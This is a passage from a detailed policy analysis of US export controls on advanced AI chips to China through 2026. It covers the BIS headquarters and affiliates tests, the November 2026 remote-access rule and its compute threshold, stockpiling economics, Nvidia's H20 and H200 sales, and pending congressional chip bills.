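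BIS answered a year later, on 31 May 2026, when it published its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) without notice. The guidance said that the 2023 headquarters test had applied all along. The National Law Review's *'Enforcement Pause' Has Limits* (2026) explains the reasoning, which was that BIS had stopped enforcing only what the Diffusion Rule added, and the headquarters test was older. In June, BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) confirmed that the guidance also covered servers containing the chips.

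Beijing criticised the guidance, but *What does Washington's latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?* (Liu, 2026) reports that lawyers saw it as more a clarification than a new restriction. This matters to sellers because a clarification also applies to past sales. Hogan Lovells warns in *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement* that BIS could pursue such cases on a strict liability basis, so a seller could be liable without having known that the buyer was Chinese.

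There is little evidence of how many chips Chinese subsidiaries bought in the meantime. NewsX's *Why US Suddenly Blocked Nvidia AI Chips From Reaching Chinese Firms Worldwide* (2026) cites Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, who thought they had bought Nvidia's Blackwell chips without licences, very likely in large numbers. An unnamed person in the semiconductor industry told reporters that the figure could be in the hundreds of thousands, but this is one person's guess, with no published method. The guidance did not provide for recovering the chips, and Mondaq notes that it let bona fide data-centre operators keep using the ones they had.

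The headquarters test also limits the easing of January 2026, under which BIS reviews sales of Nvidia's H200 to China case by case. Mondaq's *总部在哪里，管制跟到哪里* (2026), a Chinese-language analysis, points out that the easing does not cover Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, whose applications still face a presumption of denial. A Chinese company could have a better chance of getting H200s for a data centre in Shanghai than for one in Kuala Lumpur. This makes more sense if officials want every sale to a Chinese company to go through the conditions they attached to direct exports from the United States than if they want to keep the chips physically out of China.

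### Named organisations and their affiliates

Some organisations need a licence because BIS has named them. Kelley Drye's *BIS Extends Suspension Of The Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) explains that, besides the Entity List, BIS keeps a Military End-User List of organisations that support military activities. A listing can restrict a Chinese company's access to many goods besides AI chips. In July 2025, for example, BIS fined Cadence, an American maker of chip-design tools, $95 million. The company admitted that staff at its Chinese subsidiary had knowingly supplied listed organisations that develop supercomputers for China's military.

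Until September 2025 a listing covered only the organisation it named, so a listed company could buy through an unlisted subsidiary. The Affiliates Rule was meant to end this by extending the restrictions to any foreign company in which listed organisations hold at least 50 percent. The National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* (2026) explains how ownership is counted. Stakes are added together, so a company is covered if one listed organisation holds 30 percent of it and another holds 20 percent. Coverage also passes down a chain of ownership. If a listed company owns half of a second company, and the second owns half of a third, the third is covered even though the listed company's indirect share is 25 percent.

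The test is based on ownership, so a listed company that holds 49 percent of a business does not bring it under the rule, even if it controls the business through board seats. The seller must still investigate such a stake as a warning sign. If the seller knows that a listed organisation owns part of the buyer but not how much, it must find out or apply for a licence, according to Mondaq's *U.S.-China Trade Truce Extended Two Months* (2026). If several listed owners face different restrictions, the strictest apply, even if the owner subject to them has the smallest stake.

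The Affiliates Rule was in force for less than six weeks. The United States suspended it as part of a trade truce in which China suspended its restrictions on exports of rare earth minerals. BIS (2025) set the suspension to end on 9 November 2026. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) reports that BIS extended it shortly before that date, in line with an extension of the truce. Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026) notes that BIS did not change the rule, which will return after 10 January 2027 unless BIS acts again.

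The suspension makes less difference to AI chips than to other goods, because the headquarters test already covers the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. It matters more for companies with mixed ownership. If two listed Chinese companies each held 25 percent of a Thai company and a Thai family held the other half, the Affiliates Rule would cover that company, but the headquarters test might not. The suspension also matters for chips below the thresholds of entry 3A090, which the unlisted subsidiary of a listed company can often buy without a licence.

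### Military end use

Under the military test, a sale that otherwise needs no licence can require one if the seller knows that the goods are for certain military, military-intelligence or weapons uses in countries such as China. "Knowledge" in the EAR includes awareness that such a use is highly probable, so a seller cannot protect itself by ignoring obvious signs.

The test adds little for direct sales of AI chips to Chinese companies, because those sales need a licence anyway. It mattered more for rented chips before November 2026. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025) summarises a policy statement that BIS issued in May 2025 about companies that rent out computing power. If such a company, wherever it was, would use a seller's chips to train AI models for Chinese customers, the seller had to treat this as a warning sign of weapons or military-intelligence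 use. BIS could also add a foreign company to the Entity List for training models with such uses for Chinese customers.

A warning sign is much weaker than a licence requirement, because the seller had to make enquiries but could go ahead if it found no sign of military use. Military users are also hard to find this way, because a PLA institute can rent compute through a commercial cloud company, and a server maker two contracts away has little chance of noticing.

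### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company that could not buy restricted chips could still use them remotely. It could sign a contract with a data centre in Malaysia, send its software and data over the internet, and get back a trained model.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had long treated remote access to computing power as outside the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The EAR control goods, software and technology, and a company that rents out computing time sends its customer none of these. Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces the position to a January 2009 advisory opinion, which BIS reaffirmed in 2014.

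As the controls on China tightened, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose into the top ten importers of AI chips, according to the National Law Review. It attributes much of the rise to data centres serving Chinese customers. That explanation is plausible, but import figures alone cannot confirm it, because they also include chips for local and American companies and chips that smugglers later move to China.

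The rule that BIS released on 16 November 2026 added section 744.24 to the EAR. The section requires a licence to ship AI chips if the seller knows they are going to a foreign data centre that gives, or will give, companies based in Macau or a D:5 country access to more than 12,000,000 "aggregate TPP". Aggregate TPP is the sum of the TPP of all the chips. A company also counts if its ultimate parent is based in Macau or one of the 22 D:5 countries.

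Suppose a Taiwanese server maker wants to sell 2,000 H100s to a data centre in Japan, one of whose customers is a Chinese games company. Japan is an ally, so the destination does not require a licence. The server maker now has to take these steps:

1. It asks the data centre for the results of its customer checks, including whether anyone in Macau or a D:5 country directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer. If the data centre cannot or will not answer, the law presumes that the server maker knows of a prohibited use unless it can resolve the doubt.
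2. It works out how much compute the restricted customers have or will have. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, even if they are in different places.
3. If the total exceeds 12,000,000, it applies for a licence. BIS reviews applications case by case, and the usual licence exceptions do not apply.
4. If the total is lower, it can ship the servers, but it must warn the data centre that a licence will be necessary if restricted customers later go above the limit.

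The data centre bears that later duty. If it first rents the H100s to Japanese companies and then reassigns 800 of them to the games company, BIS treats the change as a "transfer (in-country)", and the data centre needs a licence even though no equipment has moved. WilmerHale notes that American operators of foreign data centres have no exemption from this control. An American company in Malaysia can therefore receive chips without a licence under the country test but still need one before renting them to a Chinese customer.

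The restrictions can also apply to customers outside the restricted countries, such as a Singaporean company that rents chips in a data centre to train a model for a Chinese company, or that supplies models to it. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes this as looking through the direct customer. Otherwise, a Chinese company could pay an intermediary to rent the chips.

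### How much compute the threshold allows

The National Law Review has converted the threshold into hardware:

| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed 12,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Nvidia GB200 rack (72 B200s) | 2,592,000 | 5 |
| Nvidia GB300 rack (72 B300s) | 3,888,000 | 4 |

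The threshold falls between 757 H100s, which total 11,984,824 TPP, and 758, which total 12,000,656. It is less than half of what the AI Diffusion Rule would have let one customer buy each year as a small order.

The limit still allows large training runs. At 40 percent of their theoretical speed, 757 H100s would finish a training run of 10^25 operations in about 13 months. TPP measures speed, not duration, so as the rule is written, a company can rent 757 H100s all year and stay within the limit, but would exceed it by renting 758 for an afternoon. Because the B300's higher TPP comes from its 4-bit speed, a customer who trains at 16 bits can rent a third less useful computing power in B300s than in B200s before reaching the limit.

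The limit applies to a data centre or a linked group of them. A Chinese company could rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected operators, or 7,000 in all, without its rentals putting any of them over the limit of 12,000,000. Slow connections between the ten sites would make it hard to train one large model across them, but the company could easily run finished models or many smaller experiments. It is less clear whether several restricted customers count together, because some summaries of the rule describe access for "companies" and others for "a company". If customers do count together, ten Chinese start-ups renting 80 H100s each from one data centre would put it over the limit.

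### Recommender systems and existing contracts

Computing power that a customer uses only for a "commercial recommender system" does not count, provided the company relying on the exclusion reports it to BIS. Online shops and social media companies use such systems to choose which products or videos to show. The system must be designed and used exclusively to rank, filter or suggest commercial products, services or content. A system that also generates text or images does not qualify.

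This exclusion lets Chinese shopping and video companies keep much of their ordinary foreign business, but applying it requires knowing what a customer is running. The same chips can train a recommender system or a language model. A data centre that only rents out machines may not be able to tell which one a customer is training, so the exclusion relies heavily on what the customer declares.

Data centres that were already providing "significant" compute to restricted companies have 90 days from 19 November 2026, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence to continue. Those that do not will "face future export restrictions", according to the rule as quoted by Morrison Foerster. WilmerHale finds the provision unclear because it does not define "significant", though BIS seems to mean the 12,000,000 threshold, or specify which existing prohibition such a licence would lift. Exporters have told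 CSIS of long waits, so many data centres could reach the deadline without an answer.

### Whether renting was already restricted

BIS maintains that some of this renting has needed a licence since 2023. The headquarters test covers chips that are "for" a Chinese company. BIS now says that this includes chips for a foreign data centre if a Chinese company is the centre's exclusive or primary remote user, with more than 50 percent of its compute. It also says that companies that broke this requirement should report themselves.

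The 2023 test, as BIS reads it, and the new test can give opposite results. If a data centre with 20,000 H100s rents 5,000 to a Chinese company, that company is not the primary user because it has only 25 percent of the compute, but its 5,000 H100s amount to about 79 million TPP, far above the new threshold. If a data centre with 1,000 H100s rents 600 to a Chinese company, that company is the primary user under the 2023 test, but its 9.5 million TPP is below the new threshold. A small data centre may therefore have a problem under the 2023 test even if its Chinese customer is below the new threshold.

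An argument for BIS's reading is that the 2009 opinion was about the service of providing computing power, while the 2023 rule was about shipping chips. A server maker that sends chips abroad knowing that a Chinese company will use nearly all of them could be said to ship them for that company. But the 2023 rule did not say so expressly, and the National Law Review describes companies that built data centres in Southeast Asia on the understanding that renting was legal. BIS's present view is also hard to reconcile with its own statement of May 2025, which treated training for Chinese customers as a warning sign of possible military use but did not say that a licence was already required when a Chinese customer used most of the compute. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past deployments "contestable", which seems fair.

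The new control could also face a legal challenge. WilmerHale points out that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give it authority over remote access, which suggests that BIS doubted it already had enough. The bill had not become law when the rule appeared. BIS avoids part of the difficulty by regulating shipments and changes of use, which the EAR already cover, but in practice the rule requires permission for a service.

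As the National Law Review notes, the rule's text does not cover compute rented from a facility in the United States. This is the rule's largest gap, and it follows from the same approach, since chips in an American data centre have not left the country and a "transfer (in-country)" can take place only in a foreign one. US authorities can demand records more easily from an operator in Texas than from one in Malaysia, and the rules on military and weapons uses may still apply to rentals in the United States. But a Chinese company whose supplier in Malaysia would need a licence to provide 758 H100s could rent 10,000 in Texas without triggering the new requirement.

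## The form and timing of controls

The remote-access rule of November 2026 took effect three days after BIS released it. The House had by then passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS directly license the rentals the rule covers, but the bill was not yet law. Officials who want to act quickly prefer rules to statutes, and letters to both. The form of a control also affects how much buyers can stockpile before it takes effect, who hears about it and how easily a later official can undo it.

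### Five forms of control

| Form | Time it takes | Who learns of it | Who can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter to one company | Days or less | The company, and its investors if it must tell them | BIS |
| Guidance | Takes effect on publication | Everyone | BIS |
| Entity List addition | Usually takes effect on publication | Everyone | A committee of several departments |
| Interim final rule | Months to write, then days or weeks to take effect | Everyone | BIS, by publishing another rule |
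| Statute | Months or years | Everyone, while Congress debates it | Congress, usually with the president |

An "is informed" letter takes effect as soon as the company receives it. BIS can also give this notice orally, if a written version follows within two working days. The public learned of the letters to Nvidia because the company had to tell its shareholders about a large loss of sales, a duty that a privately owned server maker would not have.

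BIS issues guidance to explain how it interprets existing rules, which can change what companies do without changing the regulations. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, BIS warned in May 2025 that using certain Chinese AI chips, including Huawei's Ascend models, risked breaking US export law and could lead to fines or imprisonment.

The committee that manages the Entity List, which includes the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, can add an organisation by majority vote but can remove one only by unanimous vote. A listing restricts only future deals. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) records that BIS listed the Singapore data-centre company Megaspeed on 23 November 2026. By then, Megaspeed was already a major Nvidia customer and had faced allegations that it helped supply restricted chips to China.

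An interim final rule binds companies before BIS has considered their comments. The Export Control Reform Act exempts BIS from the usual duty to consult first. The November 2026 rule took effect on 19 November, but BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Companies with goods already on the way had 30 days to complete delivery under the old rules, WilmerHale notes. Mistakes in an interim final rule therefore take effect before BIS corrects them. BIS published corrections to its October 2023 rules about six months after releasing them.

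Statutes are slow to pass and repeal. *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (Khawam, 2026) gives the example of commercial satellites. Congress feared that China was acquiring American technology, so it reclassified the satellites as defence articles in the defence bill for 1999. It did not let the president move most of them back to the Commerce Department's looser controls until January 2013.

### The main steps since October 2022

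| Date | Form | Step |
|---|---|---|
| 7 October 2022 | Interim final rule | Requires licences to send fast AI chips to China |
| 17 October 2023 | Interim final rules | Drop the link test and add the density and headquarters tests |
| 23 October 2023 | Notice to Nvidia | Applies the new chip limits to Nvidia's data-centre products at once |
| 4 April 2024 | Interim final rule | Corrects and clarifies the October 2023 rules |
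| 2 December 2024 | Rules and Entity List additions | Control high-bandwidth memory and list 140 organisations |
| 15 January 2025 | Interim final rule | Publishes the AI Diffusion Rule, with compliance due on 15 May |
| 16 January 2025 | Interim final rule | Makes foundries presume that advanced chips need a licence |
| 9 April 2025 | Notice to Nvidia | Requires a licence to sell the H20 to China |
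| 13 May 2025 | Press release and guidance | Stop enforcement of the AI Diffusion Rule; warn about Huawei chips and training for Chinese customers |
| July 2025 | Assurance to Nvidia | Promises licences for the H20 |
| 29 September 2025 | Interim final rule | Extends listings to majority-owned affiliates; suspended from 10 November |
| December 2025 | Presidential announcement | Says the United States will allow H200 sales to China |
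| January 2026 | Final rule | Moves the H200 and similar chips to case-by-case review |
| 31 May 2026 | Guidance | Confirms that the headquarters test still applies |
| July 2026 | Rule | Eases exports to the United Arab Emirates |
| 19 November 2026 | Interim final rule | Restricts remote access, adds five countries and rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule |
| 23 November 2026 | Entity List addition | Lists Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies |
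| 3 December 2026 | Congressional agreement | Clears three chip bills for inclusion in the defence bill |

Notice periods vary widely. The December 2024 rules took effect three days before their official publication, though Squire Patton Boggs notes that companies had until 31 December to comply with some parts. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg give 17 November as the start date for the October 2023 rule, a month after its release. The AI Diffusion Rule allowed four months.

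### Stockpiling before a control

A company that expects a ban can buy next year's supply of chips this year. Stored chips still work, but they tie up money and newer models soon outperform them, so a company needs a reason to buy early. A start date in a published rule can provide one, and so can press reports. In 2023, press reports suggested that BIS would update its chip controls at least once a year, which gave Chinese buyers a continuing reason to buy early.

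How long a stock lasts depends on how fast needs grow. Suppose that the compute needed to train a leading model grows 2.5 times a year, and that a country has exactly enough when a ban ends its imports. After *t* years, its stock meets this share of the need:

share = 1 / 2.5^t

That is 40 percent after one year, 16 percent after two and about 6 percent after three.

The same arithmetic shows how much a warning helps the country. To keep up with the frontier, it would need to add about 8 percent to its stock of compute each month. If it learns of the ban four months ahead and doubles its purchases, it starts the ban with 26 percent more compute than it needs, which is enough for about three months. A year into the ban, it can meet 51 percent of its needs, compared with 40 percent without a warning. If it buys at five times the normal rate instead, it has enough for about nine months and can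 still meet 82 percent of its needs after a year. A warning therefore weakens a control most when the seller has plenty of chips to deliver.

The model leaves out smuggling, renting, domestic production and software improvements. It also applies only to a buyer who wants to stay at the frontier. A weapons laboratory whose simulations need the same compute every year could use a stockpile of chips until they wore out.

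Company accounts show how hard it is to measure stockpiling. These are Nvidia's reported sales to China, including Hong Kong, around the October 2023 rule:

| Quarter ending | Sales to China | Share of Nvidia's revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 30 April 2023 | $1.59 billion | 22% |
| 30 July 2023 | $2.74 billion | 20% |
| 29 October 2023 | $4.03 billion | 22% |
| 28 January 2024 | $1.95 billion | 9% |

Nvidia's sales to China grew two and a half times in six months, while the press was reporting that tighter controls were coming. But its total revenue grew just as fast, because companies everywhere wanted AI chips. Chinese buyers may have been stockpiling, but the totals would look much the same if they were only responding to the same demand for AI as buyers elsewhere. The figures also include gaming cards. The fall in the last quarter is easier to explain, because the government cut short the month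 that the rule gave companies to prepare. Six days after releasing the rule, it told Nvidia that the limits already applied to its data-centre chips.

The evidence is clearer for chipmaking machines. In March 2023 the Dutch government said it would restrict exports of some of ASML's lithography machines, and its licence requirement began that September. China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 8 percent in the first quarter of 2023 to 24 percent in the second and 46 percent in the third. ASML said it was filling older Chinese orders while other customers postponed theirs. This explanation is compatible with stockpiling, since Chinese chipmakers had good reason to accept every machine they could get while others waited.

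### The H20 ban and its reversal

On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export its H20 chip to China, although no published threshold covered the chip. On 14 April the government said the requirement would last indefinitely. The next day Nvidia told investors that it expected to lose up to $5.5 billion on H20s it had made or ordered.

Nvidia could reuse some of the materials, which reduced the eventual charge to $4.5 billion. The charge was still large because Nvidia had made the chip for one country. Customers elsewhere could buy an H100 or something better and had little use for a chip with 15 percent of the H100's speed. Nvidia also orders memory and manufacturing capacity months ahead, so it had commitments for chips it had not yet made.

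Nvidia had sold $4.6 billion of H20s in that quarter before the ban, and said the ban kept it from shipping another $2.5 billion before the quarter ended on 27 April. That was about 35 percent of the quarter's expected H20 sales, although only 20 percent of the quarter remained. Buyers may have been hurrying to buy, or Nvidia may have planned more deliveries for the end of the quarter. At the rate planned for the rest of the quarter, a month's notice would have let roughly $4 billion more of the chips reach China.

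In July, about three months after the ban began, the government reversed its position and assured Nvidia that it would grant licences, but sales did not recover. Khawam reports that Beijing told Chinese companies not to buy the H20, citing security concerns, but thinks Beijing more likely wanted to protect its own chipmakers and press for better American chips. Nvidia sold only about $50 million of H20s in the quarter that ended in October 2025.

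### Eighteen months without enforcement

The AI Diffusion Rule shows that announcing a control well before companies must comply can leave the next administration to decide whether to enforce it. According to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025), the rule took effect on 13 January 2025, but companies did not have to comply with most of it until 15 May, after a new administration had taken office. Reed Smith (2025) reported that on 13 May the head of BIS told his staff not to enforce the rule. BIS promised a replacement but gave no date.

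The replacement took 18 months. The rule stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations until November 2026, so an exporter who looked up the law before then would have found licence requirements that the agency had publicly said it would not enforce.

In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the GAO whether the press release that ended enforcement of the AI Diffusion Rule was itself a "rule" under the Congressional Review Act. That act requires agencies to submit new rules to Congress before they take effect and lets Congress overturn them by joint resolution. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the GAO accepted in its decision of 12 May 2026 that a planned repeal was not yet open to review. But it held that Commerce's instruction to its staff not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule against anybody was a rule, because it suspended the duties of every exporter. Commerce had not submitted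 the instruction to Congress, so in Pillsbury's view the AI Diffusion Rule remained legally in effect.

BIS still did not enforce the rule, but the decision left exporters with a legal risk. The government has five years to bring an export control case, so in principle it could pursue a June 2025 sale until 2030. A company could reply that it had relied on BIS's announcement, and a case against it would look unfair. Pillsbury also points to General Prohibition 10, which bars companies from reselling or servicing goods they know were exported illegally. A buyer could therefore face questions about chips it acquired while BIS was saying it would not enforce the rule.

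The gap also caused the confusion over the headquarters test, which Baker McKenzie gives as the reason for the guidance of 31 May 2026. BIS could have prevented the confusion by listing the requirements it would still enforce in its first announcement.

### The politics of the November 2026 rule

BIS normally writes its own rules, but it described the remote-access rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council in its announcement dated 15 November (BIS, 2026). WilmerHale takes this as a sign that the agencies disagreed about whether to issue the rule. If so, BIS may not have wanted it, yet now has to interpret the rule's unclear terms, decide on licences and enforce it.

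President Trump was leaving for China on the day BIS released the rule, and was due to meet President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen on the day it took effect. He has often threatened or imposed technology restrictions before such meetings, so he may have meant the rule as leverage. However, his administration had made a concession to China within about two weeks of the new rule, extending the suspension of the Affiliates Rule shortly before 9 November as part of their trade truce.

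Domestic pressure could explain the timing equally well. On 3 November the Democrats won both houses of Congress, and their leaders promised to investigate chip exports. Newspapers had already reported that the Commerce Department failed to act on suspected smuggling. By late November both parties were calling for tighter controls.

### The three bills in the defence bill

Congress passes a National Defense Authorization Act every year, so lawmakers often attach other measures to it. On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to include the AI Overwatch Act, the Chip Security Act and the Match Act in the defense bill. Eastland reported for Bloomberg the next day that Scott's was the last approval the bills needed from congressional leaders, and that the bills had changed little, according to people familiar with the talks.

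None of the three chip bills is law yet. The House passed its version of the defence bill in July by 216 votes to 212 (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*), a week after Senate Democrats blocked the Senate's version over the war in Iran. The House version had no comparable chip provisions (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). On 3 December, the Senate majority leader, John Thune, began the procedure for a vote. He wants to combine the defence bill with government funding, which runs out on 11 December, and said the text might appear over the weekend of 5–6 December (Richman, 2026, *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill*). If Congress does not pass the package before its term ends in early January, supporters will have to reintroduce the chip bills.

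The AI Overwatch Act has changed a great deal since Representative Brian Mast introduced it in December 2025. The original text, U.S. Congress' *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2025), treats chip sales much like arms sales. BIS would have to send two congressional committees a copy of each application it intended to approve for China and certain other countries, including the quantity and end user. Congress would then have 30 days to block the sale by joint resolution. The bill would also cancel existing licences and halt new ones until the government had submitted a national security strategy.

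Unlike entry 3A090, the original bill also uses memory bandwidth to determine which processors are covered. It would cover any data-centre chip with a bandwidth of 1,400 gigabytes a second or more, whatever its total processing performance (TPP). The H20, at 4,000 gigabytes a second, is well above that threshold.

Giving Congress the power to block individual licences might rarely stop a sale, because the president could veto the resolution and Congress would need two-thirds of both houses to override him. Khawam counts about 300 such resolutions against arms sales since 1976, none of which ultimately blocked a sale. Congress exerts more effective pressure on arms sales earlier, when the State Department informally consults the committees and usually waits if a senior member objects. For chips, the duty to name the buyer and the quantity could matter more than the vote, because members of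 Congress would learn about a large purchase before delivery.

In January 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a stricter version by 42 votes to 2. It would make BIS refuse every application to send chips more powerful than the H200 to the listed countries, with no waiver. To stop companies from designing another chip like the H20, it would also ban less powerful chips that met the bill's processing thresholds if they first went on sale after 1 January 2026.

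Senators added Senator Jim Banks's version to their defence bill in July. According to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026), it would be an 18-month extension of the president's existing ban on the most advanced chips. For weaker chips, Commerce would have to certify to Congress that a sale would not reduce American supply or give unauthorised users remote access.

Accounts of the latest text differ. Lau and colleagues, writing on 1 December, describe a permanent ban, while Eastland describes a ban of at least 18 months on chips on par with Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200. Eastland's account is later and matches Banks's version, so it is probably right. If Trump signed the bill in December 2026, an 18-month ban would last until about June 2028. At growth of 2.5 times a year, the compute needed at the frontier would be four times as high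 by then. The bill would also restrict Chinese companies' remote access to chips abroad, which could settle some of the doubts about BIS's authority for the November rule.

The Chip Security Act would require a way to track exported AI chips. Under the Match Act, which covers chipmaking machines, US officials would first try to persuade allies to adopt stricter controls, and the United States would then apply its own to foreign companies such as ASML and Tokyo Electron. An earlier draft would have banned these companies from servicing restricted machines already in China, but the current draft would let them do so with US permission.

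In 2025 Nvidia and the White House got a similar measure, the Gain AI Act, removed from the defence bill. The act would have given American customers first claim on advanced chips. Trump has repeatedly said that he does not want China to have Blackwell chips, so the White House has less reason to object to the new bill, which would mainly stop him from changing his mind.

### Acting early or waiting for evidence

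If a country's stock of chips grows 2.5-fold a year, delaying a ban by a year leaves the country with 2.5 times as many chips. For a weapons laboratory with fixed needs, that delay could determine whether it ever runs short. A late listing has the same weakness, because Megaspeed could keep the chips it had already bought.

A government that acts early knows less about who will use the chips and for what, so it may hurt civilian buyers and its own industry to prevent a military use that would never have happened. The *Washington Examiner*'s *Say no to veto*, an opinion article against the AI Overwatch Act, argues that bans also encourage China to develop its own chips and deprive American companies of money for research. An early ban starts both effects sooner.

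How much a delay matters depends on the control's aim. In the stockpiling model, a country that loses its imports in 2027 falls behind the frontier just as fast as one that lost them in 2026, only a year later. A late control can therefore still preserve a lead, but it may do nothing to deny a country a fixed military capability, so waiting for proof of military use is much riskier when denial is the aim.

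### Giving notice or acting at once

Advance notice of a control lets exporters finish contracts, adjust production and point out errors. Nvidia might have avoided much of its $4.5 billion charge if it had known about the H20 ban before it ordered the chips. But the same notice could also have let Chinese companies buy more of them. Notice also gives opponents time to organise, and a new administration abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule during its four-month notice period.

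Officials can protect exporters without giving buyers much time to stockpile. The 30-day allowance in the November 2026 rule covers only goods already on the way, so buyers could not use it for new orders. The government can also let a company sell leftover stock in other countries. When a control limits what buyers may acquire, a short allowance for goods in transit is better than a long notice period. Notice makes more sense for duties such as record-keeping and customer checks, because companies need time to set them up and the delay gives buyers nothing to stockpile.

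Acting at once, however, makes rules less accurate. Companies might have told BIS in 2022 that slower links between chips would do little to limit AI training, although Nvidia would have had no commercial reason to say so. BIS could consult independent engineers confidentially before it publishes a rule.

### Fixed limits or bargaining

American officials long maintained that national security controls were not negotiable. Khawam describes the reversals over the H20 and H200 as a break with that position. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, argued that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips, because the United States would keep its influence and its companies would keep the revenue. The United States can also trade negotiable controls for concessions, as it did when it suspended the Affiliates Rule in return for concessions on rare earths.

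China can bargain too. It discouraged purchases of the H20 when Washington allowed them, and it told companies to pause orders when Washington approved the H200. Chris McGuire, the former State Department official, called the second refusal "almost certainly a negotiating tactic", since Chinese companies badly needed the compute. The influence Sacks wanted depends on Chinese companies relying on American chips, but Beijing has reportedly made some companies buy domestic chips alongside imported ones. Trading away one control also gives the other side a reason to retaliate against the next.

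Supporters of the AI Overwatch Act want to take the decision out of such bargaining. In statements published by the House Foreign Affairs Committee, one group called chips strategic technologies, "not ordinary exports", and another warned against selling an advantage for short-term profit. The *Washington Examiner* article objects that a congressional veto would unsettle allies. This is a weaker objection than the one about Chinese substitution, because the bill's restrictions apply to a short list of adversaries, and the House version would make it easier for approved American companies to install chips in other countries.

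A more serious problem is that a statute can stop officials from updating thresholds. The January House version would freeze its thresholds for at least two years after the government submitted its strategy. Under the stockpiling model, the compute needed at the frontier would grow more than sixfold in two years. A loophole could also stay open throughout the freeze unless Congress passed another law or BIS closed it under its existing powers.

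An expiry date reduces that risk. It also lets Beijing and Nvidia know when they can start bargaining again. An 18-month ban signed in December 2026 would end about seven months before Trump leaves office.

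## Sales allowed on conditions, and buyer governments' own limits

Even if the AI Overwatch Act becomes law, China may still be able to buy American chips weaker than Nvidia's Blackwell generation, as long as the Commerce Department approves the sales. Since January 2026 the main candidates have been Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. President Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that approved Chinese customers could buy them, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published a rule five weeks later. In BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), the agency's head, Jeffrey Kessler, argued that selling the H200 under controlled conditions would strengthen "the American technology ecosystem". Sales also need the consent of the Chinese government, which has mostly withheld it.

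### What the seller has to certify

An application gets case-by-case review only if the seller certifies a list of facts about supply, customers and the chips. BIS can still refuse an application that meets every condition.

The supply condition protects American buyers. The seller must show that the sale will not delay any existing or new order from a US customer for any of its advanced chips, allowing for normal lead times. It must also show that production for China will not take factory capacity away from similar or better chips for American users. By August 2026 Nvidia could hardly have certified this without qualification. In NVIDIA's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), its finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors that supply would remain a bottleneck at least until early 2028. TSMC makes the H200 and the Blackwell chips on closely related processes, so capacity for one could in principle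 serve the other. Nvidia could still argue that it meets the condition, because long waits may count as normal lead times and H200s already in stock need no new capacity. Its certificates are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell what it argued.

According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the combined TPP of a product shipped to China and Macau may not exceed 50 percent of the TPP of the same product shipped to American customers for use in the United States. For a single model, this is a limit on the number of chips. If Nvidia has sold a million H200s for use in the United States, it can send up to 500,000 to China, which would then have a third of the two countries' combined total. The American total includes all sales from the model's first sale to the date of the application. A chip that sold well in 2024 therefore has a large allowance for China even if American customers have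 since moved to newer models, though the allowance stops growing once they do.

The customer conditions are closer to the original purpose of the controls. The seller must confirm that the chips are not for military, military-intelligence or weapons use, and that neither users of those kinds nor organisations on the Entity List will have remote access to them. The seller must also describe the buyer's physical security and its procedures for screening customers. If the buyer rents out computing power, the seller must list the intended remote customers from China, Macau, Russia, Belarus, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela.

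One condition bars a buyer that rents out computing power from passing the weights of models that customers train on the chips to anyone the application did not disclose, unless BIS agrees. Read literally, this would stop Alibaba, which runs a large cloud business and has published the weights of many of its models, from doing the same with a model it trained on licensed H200s. BIS has no obvious way to detect private transfers of weights inside China.

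Under the H200 rule, BIS relies on sellers to identify military users, a practice it had dropped in its 2022 controls on chipmaking. The sellers in turn rely on information from the buyer, who knows which answers will let the sale go ahead.

Before each shipment leaves, an independent laboratory in the United States must test a sample of the chips to check that their TPP, memory bandwidth, link speed and memory capacity are no higher than the application states. The laboratory must be headquartered there and have no financial interest in the deal, and BIS can disqualify it at any time for any reason. The test would catch a seller who shipped a faster chip than the one on the licence. But Nvidia publishes these specifications and would risk its whole export business by misstating them, so the test adds only a little security. The test has a larger effect on the shipping route, because H200s,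 which TSMC makes in Taiwan, now have to pass through American customs on their way to China.

### From a revenue share to a tariff

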